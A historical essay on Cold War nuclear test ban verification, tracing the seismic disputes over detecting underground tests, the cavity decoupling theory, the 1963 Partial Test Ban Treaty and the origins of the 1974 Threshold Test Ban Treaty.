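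When a bomb explodes tightly packed in rock (a tamped explosion), much of its energy melts and crushes the surrounding rock, and this push sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls. Most of the energy then goes into raising the gas pressure, to as much as 100 times that of the atmosphere, according to the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). If the cavity is big enough, this pressure is too low to deform the rock permanently. The walls give slightly and spring back, sending out only weak waves.

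Latter estimated that this could make the signal up to 300 times smaller, which takes about 2.5 units off the magnitude. In Barth's example, the network would miss an explosion of about 300 kilotons, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the theory, a 10-kiloton explosion in salt required a spherical cavity 360 feet across, 3,000 feet underground. Since the volume must grow in proportion to the yield, Barth's 300-kiloton explosion would need a sphere more than 1,100 feet across.

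The Berkner panel discussed Latter's theory in March 1959. Berkner, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, called the design of the explosion chamber the most promising way to hide an underground test. Bethe told the panel that the possible reduction was a factor of 700, higher than Latter's 300. Yet the panel's published findings mentioned only a factor of ten or more. Richards and Zavales treat this as a less pessimistic judgement than Latter's. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the scientists involved, call it a grossly misleading understatement, though they suggest that the panel may have been cautious because nobody had tested the theory. Their account makes it unlikely that the panel had found a reason to prefer ten to 300.

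The government kept the theory secret until late 1959, partly because it feared teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. The secrecy distorted the American debate. The officials and scientists who were most worried about cavities had to base their public case on the Hardtack II data, and supporters of a ban could not respond to the cavity argument because they had not heard it.

### Technical Working Group 2

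The Soviet government finally agreed to a technical meeting, and Technical Working Group 2 opened in Geneva on 25 November 1959. Fedorov and Fisk again led the Soviet and American delegations. They disagreed at once about what the meeting was for. Fisk wanted to reassess the network in light of the new data. Fedorov treated the 1958 report almost as a legal document and dismissed the American findings as mere views.

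Much of the dispute concerned the Benioff seismograph, the standard American instrument for short seismic waves, which had recorded the Hardtack II tests. The Soviet scientists argued that its characteristics differed from those the experts had recommended in 1958, so its records were irrelevant to the network. Fisk replied that no existing instrument, including any Soviet one, met the specification. In the second week the delegations discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1958 report differed, and that each side could interpret the wording as describing its own instruments.

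The Americans then built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the 1958 text and, on 9 December, installed it in Oklahoma beside an instrument like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument built to the Soviet reading showed the first motion much less clearly. Although this result directly answered the technical objection, the Soviet scientists continued to say that the Hardtack II instruments did not match the 1958 text exactly.

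The Soviet scientists had a better argument about which readings to average. A layer hundreds of kilometres down in the Earth slows and bends seismic waves, so little energy reaches the surface between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion. Stations in this shadow zone give low magnitudes. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko excluded readings from 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres, along with two stations in southern California that read far below the others. For Blanca he got an average of 5.1, against the American 4.8. Romney insisted on using all the data, and the American statistician John Tukey accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers. Riznichenko had a physical reason to distrust readings from the shadow zone, but much less reason to drop the Californian stations, which he singled out because their readings were low.

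### Two lines through the same explosions

The two delegations also drew different lines relating magnitude, M, to yield in kilotons, Y. Romney proposed

M = 3.65 + log Y

and the Soviet scientists, who left out the smaller explosions and recalculated some magnitudes, preferred

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y.

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a 1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 on the American line and 4.2 on the Soviet one. The lines get closer as the yield rises and cross at about 45 kilotons. The two sides therefore disagreed most about small explosions, which the Soviet scientists had left out of their calculation.

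In 1958 the Geneva experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000. The Soviet scientists first put it at 7,400 and then, in their final report, at 3,000. The difference of 0.55 in magnitude between the lines explains only part of this disagreement. It should change the number of earthquakes about threefold, judging by how the number rises at lower magnitudes in later American figures for the Soviet Union. That roughly accounts for the gap between the American figure and the first Soviet one, but not for the larger gap with the final Soviet figure.

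Later formulas can be used to check both sides. The table also includes a line that Romney was apparently using in this period, according to Richards and Zavales.

| Formula | Magnitude of a 1-kt explosion | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American, 1959: 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | about 13 kt |
| Soviet, 1959: 4.2 + (2/3) log Y | 4.20 | about 7 kt |
| Romney, about 1960: 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | 3.90 | about 19 kt |
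| Nevada, published 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | about 10 kt |
| Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, published 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | about 2.5 kt |

If the magnitude scales are comparable, the later Nevada line puts a 1-kiloton explosion almost exactly halfway between the two positions of 1959, which means each delegation was wrong by about a quarter of a magnitude unit, in the direction that suited its government. Neither line fit the later Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In March 1960, Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported a signal equivalent to that of a 5-kiloton explosion at Rainier's site. This gave the Americans a hint that explosions on Soviet territory might produce stronger signals, but Latter refused to accept the claim without more details. Richards and Zavales consider the claim about right.

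### Why the scientists split by nation

In the second week, Bethe and Latter presented the decoupling theory. Latter had written a book with Teller against a test ban, and Fedorov asked Fisk whether he had come to help end testing or to prevent a ban. But Bethe was one of the best-known supporters of a ban, so his support for the theory made it hard to dismiss as an invention of people who wanted to go on testing. He later said he felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Americans thought the Soviet Union capable of cheating on a massive scale. He also had to admit that his calculations for the 1958 conference were wrong.

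One Soviet scientist argued that a large cavity would make almost no difference to the seismic signal, and another, Mikhail Sadovsky, argued that it might strengthen the signal. Barth writes that the Soviet scientists eventually rejected the theory as speculation. According to Jacobson and Stein, the scientists conceded after private meetings that the theory was sound but maintained that nobody had shown that it worked in practice. This objection was fair in December 1959, when the only evidence came from small British experiments with TNT.

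Barth finds that the scientists split entirely by nationality on the disputed questions about instruments and data, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. He finds no evidence in the transcripts that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington told the Americans to stress disagreement. The uncertainties were large enough for honest people to read the data either way, and each delegation knew which mistake its government feared more. Fisk said that his team had tried to be as careful and conservative as it could. Fedorov wanted to protect the report that a treaty could be based on.

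The British government was keen on a ban but allied to the United States. The scientists in its delegation backed the American conclusions except on magnitude and the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions, which suggests that the American case was weakest on those two points.

The delegations also could not agree on what should trigger an inspection. The Soviet proposal would have exempted any event that was in a densely populated area or too deep to reach by drilling. The Americans said that Logan and Blanca would have passed as earthquakes under the Soviet criteria. Fedorov objected that most recorded events would remain suspect under the American criteria. The group broke up on 18 December after 21 meetings. It had agreed on a list of possible improvements, but the three delegations issued separate national statements. Eisenhower publicly complained that the Soviet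 experts were "politically guided."

### Testing the theory

The United States began testing decoupling the day before the working group broke up. In Project Cowboy, which ran until March 1960, engineers dug two spherical cavities, 12 and 30 feet across, about 800 feet down in salt. They set off conventional charges of up to 2,000 pounds and recorded the signals a few miles away. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, published in the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, describes the design, which had eight explosions in the cavities and nine tamped ones for comparison.

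RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* concluded from the Cowboy tests that the principle was correct and that a factor of 300 was still the best estimate, but Richards and Zavales say that the tests indicated a lower factor. The two statements may refer to different comparisons. RAND's figure compares an explosion in a salt cavity with a tamped explosion in Nevada tuff. American scientists then believed that tamped explosions in salt gave signals about two and a half times weaker than those in tuff, so a factor of 300 relative to tuff would be only about 120 relative to salt. Gnome, a 3-kiloton explosion in New Mexico salt, contradicted that belief in December 1961 by producing larger signals than Logan, a 5-kiloton explosion in tuff.

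RAND also found that decoupling weakens only gradually if the cavity is too small, so a cheater could use a somewhat smaller hole and accept a somewhat larger signal. RAND thought the experts' network could miss a 20-kiloton explosion in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed.

A nuclear test of the theory came several years later. According to the Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site*, the United States fired Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, in a Mississippi salt dome on 22 October 1964, which left a cavity 2,710 feet down. On 3 December 1966 it fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, inside that cavity (*The Nuclear Testing Program* gives the yield). Seismologists usually estimate that the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. This is less than a quarter of Latter's estimate, but several times the Berkner panel's published figure. If the signal grows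 in proportion to yield, a 70-fold reduction would make a 20-kiloton explosion look like one of about 0.3 kilotons. The Soviet Union, whose scientists had doubted the theory in 1959, carried out a similar pair of tests in 1971 and 1976, according to *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt*.

Bethe and Latter were therefore right about the physics, but the practical threat was much smaller than one would expect from the numbers. The American engineers made Sterling's cavity with a larger nuclear explosion, which a secret tester could hardly do without attracting attention. The other method is to pump in water and dissolve the salt, as oil companies did to make storage caverns. A cheater using it would need a suitable salt deposit, a place to put enormous amounts of brine, and several years of unnoticed work. Project Dribble, the part of Vela concerned with cavities,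 planned to build a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction, even though it didn't have to hide the work.

In congressional hearings in April 1960, Teller called decoupling a grave problem with no likely remedy. Bethe doubted that anyone could use it for explosions of tens of kilotons, and the engineering record supports him. He also calculated that about 600 posts in the Soviet Union, with better instruments, might detect a decoupled explosion of 20 kilotons, but no Soviet government would have accepted that many. Whether decoupling was practical for small tests remained unsettled, and the National Academies noted in 2012 that data on decoupled nuclear explosions were still sparse and mostly old.

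### The threshold proposal of 1960

With the scientists deadlocked, the diplomats looked for a treaty that did not depend on settling the argument. On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water, in space as far out as monitors could reach, and underground above magnitude 4.75. The three countries would then do joint research to lower the limit. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* explains that the proposal set the limit in magnitude rather than kilotons to avoid the question of how strongly different rocks and cavities transmit an explosion.

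American officials believed that a magnitude of 4.75 meant 19 or 20 kilotons. The later formulas put the yield much lower, above all at Semipalatinsk, so the limit would have restricted Soviet testing there far more than anyone in Washington realised. Either side could have complied without knowing this, because both could measure magnitude. It is less clear that Moscow would have kept accepting the limit once its weapons designers learned how little it allowed.

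The proposal also changed the American position on inspection. Inspectors would visit a fixed share of suspicious events instead of all of them, which Washington estimated would mean about 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. Richard Latter of RAND, Albert's brother, showed Congress how much the number of visits depended on the network of control posts. With 21 posts in the Soviet Union, he expected 53 unidentified events a year there above the threshold, and inspecting 30 per cent of them would take 16 visits. Four more posts, placed in earthquake zones, would cut the unidentified events to 20 and the visits to 6. The governments could have agreed to more posts in exchange for fewer inspections, but American negotiators kept using much higher numbers.

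On 19 March Tsarapkin accepted the threshold and the joint research, provided that all three countries also stopped testing below the threshold during the research. In Washington John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued against accepting a halt that nobody could police. James Douglas, the deputy secretary of defence, thought that getting inspectors into a closed country was worth more than further testing. Eisenhower sided with Douglas, and on 29 March he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a voluntary moratorium on the smaller tests once the three countries had signed a treaty and arranged the research. On 3 May the Soviet Union accepted most of this and agreed to a few joint nuclear explosions for research.

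Jacobson and Stein conclude that the two sides had an acceptable framework for a treaty by mid-May, less than five months after their scientists had failed to agree on how large an earthquake Rainier resembled. Neither government had changed its mind about the data, but each had decided that it could accept some uncertainty if the treaty limited the consequences.

Three issues remained unresolved, besides the dispute over who would run the control organisation. The Soviet Union had not said how many inspections it would allow. It wanted a moratorium of four or five years, which the West thought too long. The third and hardest issue was what would happen if the research failed to make small tests detectable. The Western governments wanted to be free to test again. Tsarapkin feared that a country could obstruct the research, wait for the deadline and then resume testing. His fear was reasonable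 because, with decoupling, some explosions might always be small or muffled enough to escape detection. The Soviet scientists also refused to take part in decoupling experiments.

The leaders of the four powers were due to discuss the unresolved points in Paris on 16 May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Khrushchev refused to continue the summit unless Eisenhower condemned the flights. Eleven days after the summit collapsed, Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union saw no need for research on its territory because it did not doubt the experts' 1958 report. In July he finally proposed a specific number of inspections, three a year.

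## The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty also banned any other nuclear explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that set it off, so that no state could cover a surface bomb with a little earth and call the test underground. Properly contained underground tests stayed legal. After five years of argument over control posts and inspectors, the treaty provided for neither, and none of its five short articles mentions verification. According to Richards and Zavales, the governments assumed that national technical means, the monitoring each state does with its own equipment from outside the other's territory, would be enough.

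### What the United States could already detect

For tests in the atmosphere, that assumption was based on long experience. In September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska caught fresh radioactive debris on a paper filter. Analysts traced it to an explosion in late August, and on 23 September President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

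By early 1958 the US Air Force was running a detection network around the Soviet Union. The papers that Lay circulated that spring list ten stations for detecting the pressure wave from an explosion, nine for seismic waves and eight for the radio pulse. Aircraft from Japan, Alaska and England filtered the air for debris. Each pressure-wave station had four microphones at the corners of a square six to ten miles across. Each microphone took in air through a 1,000-foot pipe with a hole every five feet, which averaged out gusts and cut background noise about tenfold. The order in which the wave reached the microphones gave its direction, and the stations together could locate an explosion to within about 100 miles.

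The network had identified 48 Soviet tests by then, and it needed all its methods to identify them. Five tests left no trace on any ground instrument and were detected only because an aircraft flew through their debris. Aircraft found no debris from four others. The network was less reliable below 10 kilotons. For explosions below 50,000 feet over the Soviet Union, the Air Force estimated the network's chance of detecting and identifying a test at 60 to 90 per cent between 5 and 10 kilotons, and at 30 to 60 per cent between 3 and 5.

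The network had gaps. Debris from a small test at 20,000 or 30,000 feet could drift above the routine flights. After a 3-kiloton American test at 37,000 feet, aircraft found debris at 40,000 feet over Washington, but not at 10,000 or 20,000. In the southern hemisphere, a test of several hundred kilotons might go unnoticed. Britain told the Air Force when and where it would fire its twelve tests in Australia, but the Air Force detected no acoustic signal from six of them. The network also recorded about 140 underground events a year in the Soviet Union as large as a 10-kiloton explosion, and could recognise only half of them as earthquakes.

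When the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing on 1 September 1961, the acoustic stations detected the first explosion almost immediately, according to Burr and Montford. Two days later Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would police with its own detection system, but Khrushchev refused.

This was the second of three such offers. William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister who described the talks in the United Nations' *Disarmament* (1989), dates the others to April 1959 and August 1962. Khrushchev rejected those too, chiefly because they would have let underground testing continue. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with national monitoring only, on condition that underground tests also stopped while the governments worked out a control system. From then on neither side was asking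 for inspectors to police tests in the air or the sea, yet they took another 20 months to agree on a treaty. A working method of detection was therefore not enough to produce an agreement, which should otherwise have come in 1959, or in 1961 at the latest.

### Banning tests in space before the satellites flew

Space was different because the governments banned tests there before they could reliably detect them. In April 1959, Eisenhower offered to ban only what he called policeable tests, up to an altitude of 50 kilometres. The American proposal of 1960 had a similar limit. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, judged that detection was adequate for the atmosphere and the oceans, but that tests in outer space, or in lakes and other inland waters, would be hard to detect.

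The treaty banned nuclear tests in space even though the United States had not yet launched its satellites to detect them. Two weeks after the signing, Adrian Fisher of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote in favour of deploying the satellites, partly because their "mere existence" in orbit would show that the United States meant to police every environment. The first pair went up on the night of 16 October 1963, six days after the treaty took effect, and more pairs followed in July 1964 and July 1965. The Vela satellites, as they were called, carried detectors for the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a nuclear explosion gives off in space.

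The ban on tests in space was therefore a small exception to the pattern of these governments signing only what they already knew how to verify. The satellites were nearly ready, and a cheater would have had to put a bomb on a large rocket and launch it without attracting attention to carry out a single test. A state can accept weak monitoring where cheating is difficult and brings little advantage.

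### What Project Vela found underground

In March 1962, early in Vela's seismic research, American and British specialists met in Washington to agree on what their stations outside the Soviet Union could do. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962), they concluded that the stations could detect events down to about magnitude 4.75 and locate them to within 10 to 20 kilometres, but could not identify shallow earthquakes as earthquakes unless they were very large. The specialists saw no prospect of identifying an explosion by seismic means alone.

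On 7 July the Defense Department published Vela's first results, which were more encouraging. They included the lower count of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, about 40 a year instead of the 100 estimated earlier. Some Air Force scientists had shared the Soviet doubts about the old numbers, but Burr and Montford write that the work was so highly classified that the error went undiscovered for several years. With the new figures, American officials expected only 10 to 15 events a year above magnitude 4.75 that seismologists could not identify.

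Distance was also less of an obstacle than the negotiators had assumed. Seismic waves become strong again beyond the shadow zone that the scientists had argued about in 1959. On 1 May 1962, France exploded a device of 30 to 50 kilotons under the Algerian Sahara. Several new American stations recorded it, and Time reported that it was detected from more than 5,000 miles away. An array in Oklahoma, which the Americans had built to the Geneva experts' design, could detect a 1-kiloton explosion from over 2,000 miles, although it could not reliably identify one below about 5 kilotons. Seismologists found that lowering an instrument into a deep borehole, away from surface noise, made signals five to ten times clearer.

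The Coast and Geodetic Survey, a government mapping agency, was meanwhile building the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. In 1958, fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the Logan and Blanca nuclear tests had been calibrated well enough for analysts to estimate a magnitude. The new stations all used the same instruments and recorded continuously in the same format, so analysts could compare records from different continents.

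Other results showed that verification would be harder. An explosion in alluvium, the loose sediment of a valley floor, gave a signal only a seventh as large as one in tuff and a fourteenth as large as one in granite, though it would probably leave a visible crater. The most serious problem came from Gnome, the 1961 explosion in New Mexico salt. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it, but seismic waves travelled at different speeds through the crust in different regions, which caused errors in the calculated location. Seismologists put its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was really about 350 metres. Under inspection rules that the Soviet Union had proposed in 1960, anything deeper than 60 kilometres counted as an earthquake, so Gnome would have been exempt. It also lay outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors would have been allowed to search. Seismologists can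 correct for the differences in the crust, but they need events in the same region whose position they already know. They had none for most of the Soviet Union.

Vela did change American policy. In early July, the disarmament agency showed British officials a draft of a full ban that relied on national stations for seismic detection, according to Wiesner's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, went further when he landed in Geneva on 14 July, reportedly telling journalists that control posts inside the Soviet Union might not be needed. Washington corrected him the same day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, with a message saying that the government had not decided to give up the posts or reduce the number of inspections. Senator Henry Jackson, an influential sceptic, told Time that "scientific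 findings don't change fundamental principles."

On 27 August the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties, one for a full ban and one for a partial ban. Under the full ban, countries would run most of the monitoring stations themselves, to standards set by an international commission. The draft left the number of inspections blank, but the delegates said it would be lower than the 12 to 20 they had wanted before. This is good evidence that a demonstration can lead a government to ease its terms, because the change came within weeks of the results and in the direction the results supported. The same results hardened the Soviet position, and Moscow argued that such good instruments made inspections and international stations unnecessary.

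### From twenty inspections to seven

The argument over a full ban narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events in the Soviet Union.

| Date | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | number left open | none |

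The first American figure had come from the sampling rule of 1960, under which inspectors would visit a share of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75. Burr and Montford give that share as 20 per cent, and Richards and Zavales as 30. Applied to the 10 to 15 such events that remained after Vela, the rule gives between two and five inspections, roughly what Khrushchev was offering at the end of 1962. American officials had a reason not to apply it, because they had dropped the 4.75 threshold from their proposals in 1962, and a full ban would also cover the much more numerous smaller events. With those events included, the rule would have called for more than ten inspections. Neither result matches the later figures of 8 to 10 and then 7, which look like estimates of what would deter a cheat and satisfy the Senate.

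In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet representative Fedorenko argued that since Washington had cut its quota in half, the original number could never have had any foundation. This was a debating point, but it exposed a real difficulty for the side whose science is improving, because each concession that better data allow makes the previous demand look arbitrary and encourages the other side to wait for the next concession.

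Khrushchev also believed, or said he believed, that he had already met the American terms. He wrote to Kennedy that Dean had told a Soviet diplomat in October 1962 that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. Kennedy was privately willing to accept six or even five, if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. At five, the gap was only two inspections a year, but Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that he "would add not a single one." He repeated that inspection was a scheme to get spies into his country. A few months earlier the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had been passing military secrets to the West, which may have made Khrushchev more suspicious.

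In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference on arms control suggested sealed seismic stations, known as black boxes, that would record automatically. The stations seemed to offer a way around the spying problem, because foreigners would be let in only to install them. Their tamper-proof seals would also answer the Western objection of 1958 that a host government could rewire its seismographs.

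That November, the Soviet Union took up the idea, proposed three sites and agreed that international personnel could help with the installation. But it wanted the boxes to replace inspections altogether. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, replied that a black box by itself could not distinguish a test from an earthquake, which was true of every seismic station at the time. In January 1963 the two sides exchanged lists of possible sites and measurements of their background noise. The Americans thought seven boxes in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviets would not accept more than three. The talks ended on 31 January.

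### Ten days in Moscow

In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time, he did not insist that underground tests stop as well. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to try for a full ban but accept a partial one, and Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham, his science minister.

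The American and British negotiators met Khrushchev on 15 July. He had already withdrawn his offer of two or three inspections, and when they proposed safeguards against espionage, he compared them to a cat's promise not to eat mice. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, hoped to meet his Soviet colleagues, but the Americans heard that all were out of town or otherwise unavailable. After a few days the Americans and British gave up on a full ban and turned to their August 1962 draft of a partial one.

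The remaining disputes were over entry into force, peaceful explosions and withdrawal, not detection. The Soviet draft required France to ratify before the treaty could take effect, which would have blocked the treaty because President de Gaulle opposed any test ban. The Soviets dropped this demand. The Western draft allowed peaceful nuclear explosions in the three environments, for jobs such as digging canals, and gave each party a right to withdraw. The Soviet side disliked both clauses. Harriman gave up the peaceful explosions to keep the right of withdrawal, which the White House thought it needed to win over the Senate. A party could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty had jeopardised its supreme interests. This clause partly substituted for verification machinery, because a government that caught another cheating could respond without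 having to prove its case to an international commission or reveal how it knew.

The delegates finished the text on 25 July. The US Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. (Richards and Zavales give the date as 29 September, which was a Sunday.) The three governments deposited their ratifications on 10 October.

### Why the treaty came in 1963

Detectability explains much of the treaty's scope, since the negotiators exempted only underground tests, which they could not police from a distance. But fear of fallout would have led them to almost the same terms. The radioactive debris that contaminated milk was also what aircraft collected on their filters to detect tests, and a well-buried test released hardly any of it. The treaty's terms therefore cannot show whether detectability or fear of fallout mattered more.

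Fallout explains the treaty's timing better than detectability does, because the monitoring of atmospheric tests had been good enough for years. The Soviet Union and the United States tested on an enormous scale in 1961 and 1962, and radioactivity rose markedly around the world. Several scientists warned in 1962 that radioactive iodine had reached dangerous levels and that governments might have to protect milk supplies if testing continued at that rate. Khrushchev told Harriman and Hailsham that a ban in three environments would satisfy world opinion. However, people had been demanding an end to fallout since 1954, and the governments had kept testing.

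In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Waldegrave writes in the United Nations periodical that the crisis made both governments more aware that they needed better relations. Both changed their positions on inspections in the following weeks. But the crisis does not fully explain the treaty, since the January talks failed and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring. The tone then improved after Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech in June, and China was also a factor. The Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, which was preparing its first nuclear test, and Harriman thought that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate the Chinese. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador much the same at a reception.

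The United States also had less need for atmospheric tests than before, because its strategy was shifting away from very large warheads, which most needed testing in the open air. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had pointed out in July 1962 that under an atmospheric ban the United States could continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, and Kennedy wanted a larger margin. He could not get it if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, testified against him. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments." They objected to stopping tests, so better seismographs could not have resolved their objection. Richards and Zavales conclude that Congress would not have supported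 a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

The Chiefs accepted the partial ban in return for four safeguards:

- an extensive programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing promptly
- better monitoring of other countries' tests

Only the last safeguard concerned verification. The third kept ships, aircraft and staff on standby until 1993, at a cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and favoured a test ban, thought the concessions made to win the Chiefs' support did great harm to the cause of disarmament. The first safeguard supports his view. The treaty cleaned up the air, but this safeguard committed its American supporters to underground testing, which a full ban would have stopped. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried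 out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Would better seismology have brought a full ban?

Seismologists found a much better way to identify explosions in the early 1960s, just too late for the talks. Until then they had relied almost entirely on the first-motion test, which proved very unreliable.

The new method compares two kinds of seismic wave from the same event. Body waves, such as the P wave, travel through the Earth's interior and typically vibrate between once every two seconds and five times a second. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface and vibrate about once every 20 seconds. A shallow earthquake puts a lot of energy into surface waves because the fault may be kilometres long and slip for several seconds. An explosion produces comparatively weak ones because it starts in a small space and is over almost at once. Analysts therefore calculate two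 magnitudes for each event, one from its body waves (mb) and one from its surface waves (Ms). If Ms is unusually low relative to mb, the event was probably an explosion.

In June 1963, six weeks before the Moscow talks, Brune and colleagues published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Where the short-period waves were the same size, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. A later American test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (mb) would have had an Ms of about 6.1. Magnitude is logarithmic, so the test's surface waves were about 160 times smaller. This was an extreme case. Measurements in Nevada, completed in 1971, found an average difference of 0.8 units, or about sixfold. They also showed that earthquakes and explosions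 remained distinct below mb 4.

With the worldwide network, seismologists could apply the method routinely to events down to mb 4.5. They could identify about 90 per cent of these as earthquakes from depth and location alone, and could identify the rest by comparing Ms with mb. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the capability that Washington wanted in 1963, though the network would have needed more stations to improve detection in Europe and Asia.

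If seismologists had known all this in 1962, Kennedy could have accepted the three inspections Khrushchev offered and defended them with data. The Western case for inspections had rested on the claim that instruments could never positively identify an explosion. Pierce Corden, who supports a full ban, thinks one was nearly adopted in the early 1960s, and the narrow gap over inspections gives his view some support.

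The talks would probably still have failed. The new method does not work on explosions too small to produce measurable surface waves, and opponents had already shifted their argument to such explosions. In March 1963 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the proposed system would detect most tests down to 1 kiloton in granite, but that a cheater could weaken the signal 200-fold by firing the device in a cavity. The Joint Chiefs thought that a ban with no lower threshold invited cheating, and they wanted to continue testing in any case.

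Later events are consistent with this but cannot settle the question. By the time the monitoring was good enough, Kennedy was dead, Khrushchev had lost power, and both countries' weapons laboratories had built their work around underground testing. No full ban followed, although a U.S. Senate subcommittee held hearings on the prospects for one in 1971 and 1972, and in 1973 was considering a resolution calling on the president to negotiate one.

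## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the 1988 joint experiment

On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each underground nuclear weapons test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it for 16 years, during which American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit and complained that they could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, and the Senate approved the treaty on 25 September 1990. No other limit on testing followed a demonstration so directly, so this is the best case for the view that demonstrations produce agreements.

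### Why 150 kilotons

Nixon and Brezhnev had wanted an agreement on strategic weapons that summer, but neither could settle his own government's position in time. According to *The politics of verification*, by Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine, they turned to a limit on nuclear testing so that they could present the summit as a success.

The director of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets had answered, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, raised the offer to 150 because James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, would accept nothing lower. William Hyland, a former deputy of Kissinger's, later told a Soviet diplomat that the US military had originally wanted 600.

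Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, so verification probably did not determine which was chosen. A higher limit interfered less with American warhead design. Any of these limits also removed a possible Soviet advantage in testing large weapons. Large explosions in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, and testing in Alaska was politically awkward, while the Soviet Union was thought to have fired about three megatons under its Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

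The limit did not apply until 31 March 1976. Both sides could test larger warheads before then, and some of those the United States tested had two to seven times the yield the treaty would permit. The director of the Livermore laboratory told Congress in 1987 that these tests had supplied enough data for the MX and Trident II missile warheads and a new bomb.

The delay gave negotiators time to finish a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which could otherwise have served as cover for weapons tests. In this treaty, signed in May 1976, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign personnel measure the yield of a large group of explosions on site, using the underground shock wave. Moscow had therefore accepted this method in principle twelve years before the joint experiment demonstrated it.

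President Carter withdrew both treaties from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban, and his officials feared that opponents would attach conditions that ruled it out. President Reagan declined to resume talks on a complete ban, and from 1983 his administration demanded better verification of the 1974 limit before it would support ratification. Both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime, and they carried out about 500 tests between them before the 1974 treaty took legal effect.

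### Hot rock under Nevada

Seismologists anywhere in the world could detect and identify a 150-kiloton explosion, but they had difficulty telling it from one of 200 or 300 kilotons. American analysts converted magnitude to yield with a formula based on explosions in Nevada and French explosions in the Sahara. Both places lie above unusually hot rock, which absorbs much of the energy in a P wave on its way down. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is older and colder and lets more of the wave through, so an explosion there looks larger from abroad than one of the same yield in Nevada or the Sahara.

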